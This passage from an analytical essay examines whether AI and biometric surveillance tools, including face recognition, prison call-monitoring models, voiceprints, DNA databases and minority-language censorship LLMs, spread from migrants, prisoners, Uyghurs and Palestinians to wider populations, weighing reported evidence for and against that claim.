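Courts have so far said more about errors. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud. Osorio says the detective relied on a face match alone, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The ruling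 is hard to reconcile with treating a match as definitive. But the case concerns an ordinary criminal arrest, and one district judge's ruling doesn't bind ICE across the country.

Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using Mobile Fortify. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee criticized ICE in their *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* for deploying the app while it was still in beta. Six Democrats later proposed a bill that would restrict Mobile Fortify and abolish the version for local police, and other bills would limit face scanning away from border crossings. None is known to have become law. Opposition has also come from outside the Democratic Party, including from Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute, who told NPR that giving local police the app was a "Bill of Rights disaster" waiting to happen.

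### A benefits check becomes a check on voters

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is the clearest example of planned extension. The government set it up after a 1986 immigration law so that benefits offices could check whether an immigrant qualified. An office entered a number from the person's immigration papers to get their immigration status. People born in the United States had no such number, so SAVE couldn't look them up.

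Some states began using it on voters long before the present administration. In 2012, after a legal dispute, the federal government let Florida check registered voters the state suspected of not being citizens. The state still needed an immigration number for each person, which kept the searches small.

In spring 2025, the Department of Homeland Security removed that limit. It connected SAVE to Social Security records, let states search by Social Security number and upload names in bulk, and stopped charging them. A state could now check its whole voter roll, including US-born citizens. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that officials had checked about 49.5 million registrations and referred about 10,000 (roughly 0.02 per cent) for investigation.

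Even that small share includes citizens. Social Security records can be out of date because immigrants who become citizens don't always tell the Social Security office. In October 2025, Texas announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 of the state's more than 18 million voters as "potential noncitizens". Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the people on their part of the list had shown proof of citizenship when they registered.

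Supporters of these checks say that only citizens may vote in federal elections and that states must keep accurate rolls. They can also point out that a flag usually leads to a letter asking for proof of citizenship, and that no state should remove a voter based only on a SAVE result. Critics answer that some citizens will miss the letter or lack the documents. The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs sued in September 2025, arguing that the government had built a national citizenship database without following privacy law. That November, a federal judge declined to halt the searches while the case continued.

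SAVE reached voters because officials redesigned a tool for checking immigrants so that it could check everyone on a voter roll, not because those voters happened to be near immigrants. The change took almost 40 years from the 1986 law, but most of the expansion happened within a few months, once the government joined two databases it already had. The case also bears on political voice, because a wrong result can keep a citizen from voting.

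### Drivers far from the border

British police developed number-plate cameras in the 1970s and used them to find stolen cars, so the technology didn't start with migrants. The US Border Patrol, part of CBP, later put the cameras on roads near the border to catch smugglers of drugs and people.

In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Border Patrol was using license plate cameras to monitor drivers well inside the country. Software flagged journeys as suspicious based on where a car had come from, where it was going and which road it took. Agents then asked local police to stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding, and not mention the tip. The agency had hidden some cameras in traffic barrels and placed others near Phoenix, more than 120 miles from the Mexican border. It could also search data from plate readers that private companies ran for police elsewhere.

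In 2022, a sheriff's deputy near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott as he drove home to Houston. Officers searched his truck for more than an hour and found nothing. Schott's lawsuit revealed messages between Border Patrol agents and local officers.

CBP told the Associated Press that it uses plate readers under strict rules to find threats and disrupt criminal networks. The searches may well catch smugglers, but the agency has published no figures showing how many innocent drivers officers stop for each smuggler they catch.

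Border Patrol may now monitor Americans' finances as well as their journeys. In September 2026, Cushing, a writer for the blog Techdirt, described a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse both and pass the results to local police, who stop people not suspected of any specific crime.

This is also planned extension, but of an unusual kind, because roadside cameras record every car and so recorded citizens from the first day. The agency extended the area it watched, the data it combined and the suspicions that could lead to a stop. ICE may have scaled back its own plate-reading tool, which it began using in September 2025 and moved back to a pilot in the 2026 inventory without giving a reason. But FedScoop notes that ICE deleted the tool's entries on safeguards at the same time and that pilots face looser requirements, so the change may only be a new label.

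### Migrants' DNA in a criminal database

The FBI's national DNA system, CODIS, lets police compare DNA from a crime scene with profiles of known people. Each profile records a small set of markers, enough to tell people apart but not to reveal much about their health. State databases began around 1990 with people convicted of sexual or violent crimes. They then grew to cover other offenders and, in many states, people who had been arrested but not convicted. In 2013, the Supreme Court upheld collecting DNA from people arrested for serious crimes.

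DNA collection reached migrants after all of these groups. A 2005 law allowed the government to take DNA from foreigners in immigration detention, but the government largely exempted them until the Justice Department ended the exemption in 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University found that the Department of Homeland Security then added more than 1.5 million profiles in about four years. WIRED reported that Customs and Border Protection had taken DNA from more than 133,000 children and teenagers, including a four-year-old. Many of these people had committed no crime except crossing the border without permission, and some had committed no crime at all.

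The government argues that the database helps solve crimes and identify people who give false names, and says it treats detained migrants like other people in federal custody. Critics reply that a civil immigration case is not an arrest for a serious crime, and that police can now compare a four-year-old's profile with crime scene evidence for the rest of the child's life.

Like ankle monitors, DNA collection thus spread from Americans with convictions to foreigners who can't vote. Some citizens' profiles have also entered the database this way. The Georgetown researchers later found that CBP had taken DNA from nearly 2,000 US citizens between 2020 and 2024, some as young as 14. Officers had detained them at border crossings, often without recording a criminal charge. These citizens seem to have been caught up in a system meant for noncitizens, since they are a tiny share of the total and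 no policy called for collecting citizens' DNA in bulk.

In November 2025, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a rule that would extend its power to demand biometrics to anyone connected with an immigration application, including citizens who sponsor a husband or wife. The department could ask for DNA to prove a family relationship. The rule would still reach only citizens with immigrant relatives, and DNA used to prove parentage need not go into a criminal database.

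### SmartLINK has stayed with people under supervision

SmartLINK is a phone app that ICE uses to monitor migrants it has released while their cases continue. They check in by taking a selfie, which the app compares with an earlier photo, and the app records the phone's location. By late 2022, ICE was using it on well over 200,000 people at a time. Migrants who would otherwise be detained or wearing an ankle monitor may prefer the app.

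BI Incorporated, the company behind the app, belongs to the private prison operator GEO Group. BI also sells SmartLINK to probation and parole agencies, which supervise many citizens. These agencies bought BI's ankle monitors long before ICE did, so the app has spread through existing business ties between two groups under official supervision. The app isn't known to have reached people outside the courts, prisons and immigration system.

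ICE has dropped one tool it used alongside such monitoring, the "Hurricane Score," which rated migrants from one to five on how likely they seemed to disappear before their cases ended. ICE started using the score in February 2019 and had retired it by July 2026. It gave no public reason, but Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the score probably hadn't helped in the way ICE intended.

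## What is being tried in prisons, and has it left them?

American prisons record most prisoners' phone calls, but staff have only ever had time to listen to a small share. Securus, one of the two companies that dominate the prison phone business, is now using its recordings to train AI models that look for signs of crime in new calls. Prisoners have weaker privacy rights than almost anyone else, and in most states they can't vote. If new surveillance tools are tried first on people with little political voice, we would expect many of them to be tried first in prisons.

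### How a call becomes a lead

Securus began building the models in 2023, and its president, Kevin Elder, described them to MIT Technology Review in December 2025. The company already had a huge archive of recorded calls. It trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, and says it can build others for a single state or county. The model scans new conversations, sometimes as they happen. It can also analyse video calls, text messages and emails, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. When a passage looks suspicious, the software alerts a human agent, who reviews it and decides whether to act. Investigators can then go through the prisoner's earlier calls, search a cell or open a criminal case.

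Securus says its monitoring has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity. But according to Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*, the company gave no specific examples of how AI had helped and hasn't said where the models are running. Without a list of sites, nobody outside the company can check whether violence or smuggling fell in the prisons that tried the models.

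Even accurate software would raise many false alarms, because few calls involve a crime. Let *p* be the share of calls in which somebody plans a crime, *s* the share of those calls that the software catches, and *f* the share of innocent calls that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged call really involves a crime is

*ps* / (*ps* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that one call in 10,000 involves a crime, and that the software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million calls, it would catch 90 of the 100 that involve a crime and flag almost 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones the human agents would listen mostly to harmless private calls, and an agent who has heard a hundred of those in a row may stop paying attention.

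### Keywords and voiceprints

LEO Technologies, a rival company, started with a simpler method. Its Verus system searched calls for keywords and used Amazon's speech recognition to transcribe the calls it flagged. The jail in Suffolk County, New York, began using it in April 2019, after the sheriff asked the federal government for $700,000 to fight gangs and violent crime. In *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*, Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski used public records to trace how jails used Verus.

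Staff in Suffolk County soon also looked for prisoners who had smuggled phones or were illegally collecting unemployment benefits. They sometimes searched for the Spanish word "mara", which can mean a gang or just a group of friends. During the pandemic, LEO flagged thousands of calls containing words such as "cough", which may have helped jails find outbreaks. But the system also flagged a prisoner who told his father that the jail was covering up an outbreak and talked about contacting the media. Nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees received a report on that call.

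In Calhoun County, Alabama, officials searched for calls in which prisoners said the jail was clean, hoping to use them against lawsuits. A LEO executive then mentioned this in a sales pitch to another jail. So within about a year, jails that had bought the system to fight crime were using it to protect themselves from critics. An LLM would make that easier, because staff could ask it for every call in which somebody plans to complain about the jail, without guessing the prisoner's words.

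Prisons use voiceprints to check who is speaking on a call. A prisoner normally enters a personal identification number (PIN) to make a call, but prisoners lend, sell and steal PINs. The Intercept reported in 2019 that prison authorities had collected voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of prisoners. One man said that staff at New York's Sing Sing prison told him he would lose his phone access unless he read some phrases into a phone.

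LEO's Verus Voice AI, launched in July 2026, builds voiceprints continuously from the calls themselves. LEO advertises it as a way to check whether a voice matches the owner of a PIN, which is a one-to-one comparison. But Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, noticed that LEO also invites agencies on its product page to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for a match. Such a search is a form of identification, and the sample could come from someone who has never been in prison. LEO says that qualified staff review every finding before anyone acts on it.

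A companion product analyses footage from prison cameras. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* reports that the product recognises people by their face and walk, records who spends time with whom, and looks for fights and falls. LEO also claims the product can tell from facial expressions that an attack may be imminent. Using cameras to spot fights is reasonable, but predicting an attack from someone's expression is closer to the border lie detector that no European agency adopted.

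### The person who picks up the phone

A relative who takes a prisoner's call usually hears a warning that the prison is recording it, and consents by staying on the line. The relative and the prisoner probably do not know that a company may use the conversation to train an AI model.

ICE may go further. In October 2026 it asked companies about a system that would make voiceprints from archived calls by detained migrants. Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees (SCOOP)*, reports that the system would also make voiceprints of the people outside detention who answered those calls. When a company asked how long ICE would keep the voiceprints, ICE said it had not specified a period. ICE was only requesting information, so it may never buy the system. If it does, a database could hold the voiceprint of a citizen who once took a call from a detained cousin.

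Calls between prisoners and their lawyers are supposed to be confidential, and LEO Technologies (2026) says it analyses only "non-privileged" communications. But a phone system can usually exempt a lawyer's call from recording only if it recognises the lawyer's number. A 2018 lawsuit accused Securus of storing recordings and transcripts of calls, including privileged ones. Securus settled, and the prison authorities renewed its contract. Even a system that recognised every lawyer's number would not protect prisoners' calls with their families, in which they also discuss their cases. Jails using Verus have flagged calls containing the Spanish word for lawyer.

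*The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how prisoners experience these tools. The researchers held four focus groups and five interviews with 12 former prisoners and five relatives, and asked about the tablets, kiosks and messaging apps in prisons in the Puget Sound region of Washington State. They found their first participants through advocacy groups, and those participants suggested others. They did not interview current prisoners, prison staff or companies. People in contact with an advocacy group may well be more critical than most former prisoners, and the researchers don't claim that their results hold elsewhere.

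All the participants described widespread censorship, and all complained, unprompted, about prices and faulty devices. One said that he and another prisoner could send the same image and only one copy would get through. None of them had felt free to refuse the monitoring. "You give consent by being there," one former prisoner said. Another was still afraid to search the internet or join social media after release, in case it wasn't allowed. Most of these experiences involved staff reading messages, not AI, so we can't tell from the study whether automatic monitoring would make people even more cautious.

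### Prisoners pay for their own monitoring

Prisoners and their families pay for much of this surveillance through the price of calls, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) caps. In July 2024, under a new law meant to make calls affordable, the FCC excluded most security costs, including call monitoring and voice biometrics, from the lower bounds it used to set the caps. In October 2025 it included them all again. Companies had reported $569.9 million in security costs, 34.4 per cent of all the costs they reported, according to the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025).

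The FCC said it couldn't separate the cost of security needed to run a phone service from the cost of ordinary police work, because companies had sorted their costs inconsistently. It decided to count all of these costs until it had better data. Providers other than the two largest together put only about 3.3 per cent of their expenses under security. Either the two largest do nearly all the expensive monitoring, or they count some costs as security that other companies put elsewhere.

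The FCC also argued that the lower caps threatened phone service. One company had stopped serving four small jails in Arizona and New Mexico, which went back to supervised payphones. Prison Phone Justice, which campaigns for cheaper calls, found only one jail that had cut off calls altogether because of the 2024 caps. Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* says that neither the companies nor the FCC ever published data to support their claims.

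The cap for state prisons rose from 6 cents a minute to 11, so a 15-minute call can now cost $1.65 instead of 90 cents. That is eight or nine hours' pay at the prison wages one of Eiger's participants described. According to Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Raises Phone Rate Caps, Increasing Burden on Poor Families*, the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises estimates that the new caps cost families $215 million a year more than the 2024 rates. Worth Rises' director, Bianca Tylek, complained that Securus was "actually charging them while collecting their data".

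Paying for AI was part of the FCC's plan when it postponed the 2024 caps in June 2025. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that the delay could lead to "broader adoption of beneficial public safety tools", including advanced AI. In October 2026 a federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 order, UCC Media Justice reported, but the FCC had already replaced it. Challenges to the replacement are before the same court.

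A sheriff who can pass on the cost of a tool has less reason to ask whether it works. Cook County, Illinois, considered Verus for preventing self-harm but decided it was too expensive. Passing on the cost helps explain why monitoring tools would start in prisons, but it also makes them harder to sell elsewhere, because most people could switch to a phone company that didn't charge them for monitoring their calls.

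### Does the monitoring make prisons safer?

Prison officials have good reasons to listen to calls. Some prisoners threaten witnesses and arrange drug deliveries by phone, and suicide is the leading cause of death in American jails. Many prisons also have too few staff. Kevin Catalina, the undersheriff who helped run Verus in Suffolk County, says it has prevented suicides, uncovered human trafficking and solved violent crimes.

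Suffolk County has also produced some of the few available figures. Verus monitored more than 2.5 million calls there between April 2019 and May 2020, which led to 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or one for every 26,000 calls. If several of those reports prevented a suicide or a murder, many people would accept the loss of privacy. But we can't tell from the county's total how many did, and staff choosing calls to listen to without Verus would have found some of the same cases.

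There is better evidence that software can notice things staff miss. At one prison, prisoners who wanted to reach an unapproved number would call a friend or parent and ask for a "three-way", code for adding another person to the call. New Scientist's *Prisoners' code word caught by software that eavesdrops on calls* reports that nobody monitoring the calls had spotted the code until software went through the recordings. These calls broke a phone rule, but they didn't necessarily involve a crime.

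Prisoners planning something serious can also avoid the monitored phones. *FCC Moves to Let Prisons Jam Contraband Cellphones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC scheduled a vote for 19 November 2026 on letting prisons jam smuggled mobiles, which prisoners use to order killings and coordinate gangs. If the most dangerous calls are made on smuggled phones, AI monitoring of the official ones will mostly cover prisoners who are following the rules or are careless. Jamming might then improve safety more than better monitoring would.

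A state could settle much of this by introducing the software in half its prisons, chosen at random, and comparing assaults, overdoses and suicides between the two groups a year later. No such trial is known, yet jails keep buying the software. The Orleans Parish jail in Louisiana, for example, plans to monitor calls with AI, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

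### Banks and call centres had it first

Automatic searching of recorded speech began outside prisons. The software that found the "three-way" code came from Intelligent Voice, which had developed it for British banks. Industry rules require banks to record calls, so banks, like prisons, had far more audio than anyone could listen to. By the mid-2000s, call centres were using similar software to find angry customers and check on staff. Many call-centre workers are badly paid and can't easily refuse to be monitored, but the customers come from every part of society.

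These were business calls. For private conversations, the earliest known targets did have little political voice. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe the NSA searching intercepted calls for keywords in the mid-2000s, including calls in Iraq during the American occupation. That supports the claim that these tools are tried first on such people, but it puts the first use in a war zone more than a decade before Verus reached Suffolk County.

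Banks also use voiceprints to let customers log in by phone. Biometric Update's *V2verify voice biometrics tech added to Inzenius time and attendance solution* describes an attendance system for employers that uses voice recognition. Neither use is known to have come from prisons.

Jails also began using heart-rate wristbands years after millions of people had bought fitness trackers with the same kind of sensor. The sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, wants to buy wearable devices that track prisoners' heart rate and body temperature, and jails in Colorado, Alabama and elsewhere in Arizona already use similar ones, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The devices could alert a guard to an overdose in time to save a prisoner's life. They differ from consumer trackers in who sees the readings and whether the wearer can take the device off.

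Prisoners do seem to be among the first people whose private calls an LLM searches for crime, but a similar use of AI reached well-off phone buyers at about the same time. Google began testing scam detection on its Pixel phones in November 2024, around when Securus started its pilot. The feature uses AI to listen for signs of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer. The phone's owner decides whether to turn it on, the analysis happens on the phone, and only the owner gets the warning. Prisoners have no such control over Securus's tool, which alerts agents who may help to punish the speaker.

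### Where prison tools have gone

The clearest spread beyond prisons has been into immigration detention, which holds another group with little political voice. In 2021, about two years after the Suffolk County pilot began, Texas hired LEO to work with facilities handling a surge of migrants at the Mexican border. ICE's request for voiceprints would bring the same methods into federal detention.

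Information from prison calls has been shared more widely than the software. According to Suffolk County's records, LEO shared intelligence from Verus with more than two dozen police and immigration agencies and divisions. Some of that intelligence concerns prisoners' "associates". Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people often can't find out whether they are on a list of associates or how to get off it.

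No call-monitoring product is known to have spread from prisons to ordinary workplaces or schools. Employers already have call-centre software and bossware, and schools have their own suppliers. Gaggle, an American company, was scanning pupils' emails and documents for signs of self-harm or violence years before Securus began building its models. It sent suspicious passages to human reviewers. Police are a more likely market. LEO now advertises Verus ION, which combines calls, voices, video and other records, to "corrections and public safety agencies", but no police force outside the prison system is known to use it.

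Securus has already sold police one tool that reached far beyond prisons. It located the mobile phones of people whom prisoners called, but in 2018 the New York Times reported that police could also use it to find almost any mobile phone in the country within seconds. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or other legal document, but Securus did little to check what they uploaded. Prosecutors said a sheriff in Missouri had used it without court orders to track people including a judge and members of the state highway patrol.

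The location data came from the phone carriers through middlemen who also served marketing firms, so companies had located other people's phones before those of prisoners' relatives. But the service spread from tracking people who took calls from prisoners to tracking people with no connection to a prison, some of them powerful. The main carriers cut off Securus's access after a senator demanded an explanation and the newspaper published its story. By then the sheriff had already tracked people with the service, which prosecutors said he used between 2014 and 2017.

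## Where did tools used to watch Uyghurs and Palestinians go next?

The Uyghurs of Xinjiang, in north-west China, and the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza live under some of the closest surveillance in the world. Neither group can vote out the government that watches it. Writers often call both places laboratories, which implies that the tools will later be used elsewhere. A government could use them on the rest of its own population, or the companies that made them could sell them to foreign police.

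### How the Xinjiang system picks people out

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that combines records on people in Xinjiang and sends officers to investigate anyone it flags as unusual. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for a programme of this kind. Two years later, the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the system, and a Berlin security company reverse engineered it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the findings. The investigators had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials, but not the central system or anybody's real records.

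Officials type in much of the data during home visits, in the street or in "political education" camps. The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, bank account, political affiliation and car colour. The central system adds information from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones. It links everything to the person's national identity number.

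The system then looks for irregularities, such as driving a car registered to another person, using more electricity than normal, staying abroad "too long" or leaving one's home district without permission. An officer receives an "investigative mission" on the app, questions the person or their relatives, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. The officer may also check the person's phone for any of 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp. Some people whom officials judge untrustworthy end up in the camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people.

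Much of this needed no AI. Many of the flags seemed to come from simple "if *a*, then *b*" rules, and Human Rights Watch suspected that the system was less sophisticated than officials claimed. It also depended on a lot of human labour. Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents since 2014, and one of them complained that colleagues' eyes were red from entering data into the IJOP.

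The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism, and there had been serious violence in Xinjiang, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. But most of the behaviour the app treats as suspicious has no clear connection with terrorism, and most of it has nothing to do with religion. The system seems to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang, including millions of Han Chinese, although the mass detentions were of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

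### Was Xinjiang a laboratory for the rest of China?

According to Human Rights Watch, Xinjiang's surveillance systems share their basic design with those that police are planning and building throughout China. Most parts of that design are older than the IJOP and came from outside Xinjiang, so the similarity does little to support the laboratory view.

Around 2000, China's Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield Project, which linked police databases across the country. In 2003 it began to adopt "intelligence-led policing", a method that British police had pioneered in the 1990s. In 2004 Beijing tried out the "grid system", which divides a city into small units for closer watching. A national programme called Sharp Eyes began in 2015 with the goal of covering all important public places with cameras by 2020. Street-corner police stations did spread from one group with little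 political voice to another, but they came into Xinjiang from Tibet, along with the Communist Party official who had run that region.

Maya Wang, who led the research on the app, told BuzzFeed News that the IJOP was "unique" and "the system of systems" (*Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*). The system could be unique even if its parts were ordinary. Xinjiang's officials went furthest in joining those parts together and acting on the results.

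The best evidence for the laboratory view is a national big-data centre that CETC, the Xinjiang police and researchers from the Ministry of Public Security set up in Urumqi in 2017 to study how to predict people's behaviour. A national centre presumably does research for national use, but Human Rights Watch found no product that had left it. The app also suggests that the IJOP was not connected to other provinces. When officers lost track of someone, they could record that the person "has left Xinjiang", which a connected system would already have shown.

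The Chinese government began controlling everyone's movements by phone in the rich eastern city of Hangzhou, without first testing the method on Uyghurs. In February 2020 the city introduced a health app that showed a green, yellow or red code, and most of the country soon had something similar. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes red for more than 1,300 people, most of them ordinary savers, to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits.

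This is roughly what the simple model of political cost predicts. Han Chinese can't vote out the Communist Party either, so their objections have little chance of succeeding, and the government has less reason than a democracy would to start with a minority.

One company has extended its satellite work from Xinjiang to richer parts of China. In 2018 Guoxing Aerospace helped develop a satellite that watches Xinjiang's roads and uses AI to analyse the pictures on board. In 2024 it worked on another, which covers Hong Kong and the neighbouring cities of Guangdong. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) treat both as surveillance tools in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The developers list uses such as farming, disaster response and traffic as well as security. The second satellite therefore shows that the company found new customers, but not that anyone in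 Hong Kong is watched in the same way.

### Language models for Uyghur and Tibetan

In China, LLM censorship reached the Han majority before it reached minorities. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance already sell AI tools that find and delete banned material in Chinese. As Ryan and colleagues explain, the LLMs behind such tools work in Chinese, and China's commercial models handle minority languages badly. About 12 million of China's 1.4 billion people are Uyghur and 6 million are Tibetan, and not all of them use their own language online. A company has little to gain from building an expensive model for so few people, so for a time the automatic censors used on the Han majority couldn't read Uyghur.

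The state is now paying to close this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops LLMs in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its researchers collect posts, identify keywords and emotions in the text, pictures and video, and mark material as sensitive. They want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that follows topics as they spread and gives early warnings. The laboratory says on its website that this is necessary because people with "ulterior motives" spread false information to undermine ethnic unity.

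Ryan and colleagues found that the government was developing such systems and, in some cases, already testing them. Most of their evidence comes from research plans, official announcements and procurement notices, which are good evidence of what officials want but not of how well the systems work. China also announced a Tibetan LLM in November 2025, according to Tibetan Review. Tibetan speakers could use such a model to translate letters, but censors could also use it to read them. An interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) says that state institutions are building these models to detect dissent, religious activity and cultural advocacy.

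The next targets may be abroad. The Minzu laboratory says its monitoring research applies equally to China's minority regions and to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure investment. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. Kevin Zhang, a computer scientist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, developed opinion monitoring and minority-language software for the crackdown in Xinjiang and now works on similar systems for Belt and Road countries.

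Zhang's career is the clearest link between Xinjiang and later surveillance elsewhere, because he is adapting the same methods himself. In 2021 he listed languages that the work could cover, including Hindi, Burmese and Indonesian. He also listed Cantonese, which tens of millions of people speak in southern China and Hong Kong, so the methods could be used elsewhere in China as well as abroad. But he was talking about the future, and no foreign or Cantonese system is known to have come from his work in Xinjiang.

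### Faces at the checkpoint

In 2021 the Washington Post reported that Israeli soldiers in the West Bank were photographing Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf. The app compared each face with a database and showed a colour indicating whether to arrest the person, detain them or let them pass. In 2023 Amnesty International described a related system called Red Wolf. At checkpoints in the city of Hebron, a camera scanned the face of each Palestinian passing through, and the system added any face it didn't recognise.

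The army told the Post that it carried out routine security operations to fight terrorism and improve Palestinians' quality of life, and that it couldn't discuss its capabilities. A face scan can speed up a queue, as it does at an airport, but Palestinians in Hebron can't take another route home or ask for a manual check, and Israeli settlers in the city don't have to go through the same scans.

Blue Wolf does much the same job as Mobile Fortify, but that doesn't mean one led to the other, because San Diego's police had a similar tool years before anyone reported on Blue Wolf.

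In Gaza, the Israeli army greatly expanded face recognition after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the US military academy's Lieber Institute, the UN had said by 23 November that displaced Palestinians had to show identity cards and undergo what looked like a face scan. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, was comparing faces from checkpoints, crowds and drone footage with a database it had built without people's knowledge.

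The unit used the programme to look for Israeli hostages and members of Hamas, but officers told the newspaper that the software sometimes wrongly marked civilians as militants. Soldiers detained and interrogated the poet Mosab Abu Toha, who has no known links to Hamas, after a checkpoint camera picked him out. He told the Times that he hadn't known Israel was recording his face.

The army said it carried out necessary operations while making significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people, and again wouldn't discuss its capabilities.

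The software included a product from Corsight, a Tel Aviv company, and Google Photos, which groups a user's pictures by face. According to Biometric Update's *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers and obscure the answers*, soldiers found Google's product better at recognising partly hidden faces but kept using Corsight's because they could customise it. Corsight declined to comment. Google said that its free product doesn't identify unknown people in photographs. That is true of the product alone, but Unit 8200 could supply the names from its own records.

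Contrary to the spread claim, hundreds of millions of people were using Google Photos to sort their own pictures before the Israeli army used it on Palestinians. Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, may have followed a similar route. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* describes leaked documents about how the army analysed the pictures with Rekognition during the war. Amazon had released the service in 2016, and by 2017 a sheriff's office in Oregon was using it to search for suspects.

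Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* adds that the documents don't show how accurate the matches had to be, or that any match led to an arrest. Amazon's cloud division said it can't see what its customers do with its services. The army declined to comment.

### A model trained on intercepted conversations

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was training an LLM on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The unit wanted to ask questions about the people it was watching and get answers drawn from the whole collection. Commercial models worked well with formal written Arabic but poorly with spoken dialects. China's state laboratories had the same reason to build their own models, since no company had made one that could process the language of the people they wanted to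 monitor.

The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether anyone had started using it. Reservists who worked for large technology companies in civilian life had helped build it. The army refused to discuss the tool, saying only that the army uses various intelligence methods to identify and stop terrorist activity.

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, saying its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. The decision came after pressure from Microsoft's employees and investors, who had much more say over the company than Palestinians did.

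The model is not known to have had a second user. It may also be harder to pass on than face recognition software, because it processes Palestinian Arabic and contains Israel's secrets, which Israel has good reasons not to sell to a foreign police force. The method would be much easier to copy, because any agency with a large archive of calls could train a model the same way, as Securus did with calls from American prisons.

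### From Gaza to Essex

Police in Essex, a county east of London, use Corsight's software in vans that scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist, according to Byline Times' *Police Force Faces Backlash Over Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). They bought the system from a British contractor, Digital Barriers, and started using it regularly in August 2024, ten months after the war in Gaza began.

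By February 2026 the cameras had scanned almost 2.6 million faces, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a review by the senior officer in charge. The police counted 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests, or one arrest for every 21,500 faces. Nearly everyone scanned was an ordinary person in a town centre or at a public event, and could vote.

Corsight supplied both Gaza and Essex, but the two customers probably received different versions of its software. The Verge's *Israel quietly rolled out a mass facial recognition program* (2024) describes the Gaza software as a "custom tool". Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a version called Apollo 4 for Essex. Both may contain the same matching algorithm, and Corsight may have improved it with what it learned in Gaza, but no public evidence shows either.

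Dates in the police review suggest that Essex would have bought such a system anyway. The force's ethics committee discussed live face recognition in July 2023, before the war in Gaza, and a pilot had taken place by December. When the police chose a supplier in the first half of 2024, Corsight showed them American tests from July 2022 of its accuracy and bias. So the evidence that reassured this buyer doesn't seem to have come from Gaza, although a salesperson may have mentioned Gaza.

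Live face recognition wasn't new to Britain either. Police first used it at a music festival in 2015, four years before Corsight existed. The London and South Wales forces, which did the most to establish it, use software from NEC, as Mobile Fortify does. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 forces had used the technology by 2026.

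The rules in Essex also differ from those in Gaza. Essex officers must justify each watchlist, which may contain people such as suspects and missing persons, and they delete the camera footage within 31 days. The army in Gaza was building a catalogue of the population. Essex Police told Byline Times their purchase followed a "rigorous and competitive process" with data protection checks. Tony Porter, Corsight's chief privacy officer and formerly Britain's Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said the technology meets the highest standards of fair use and transparency.

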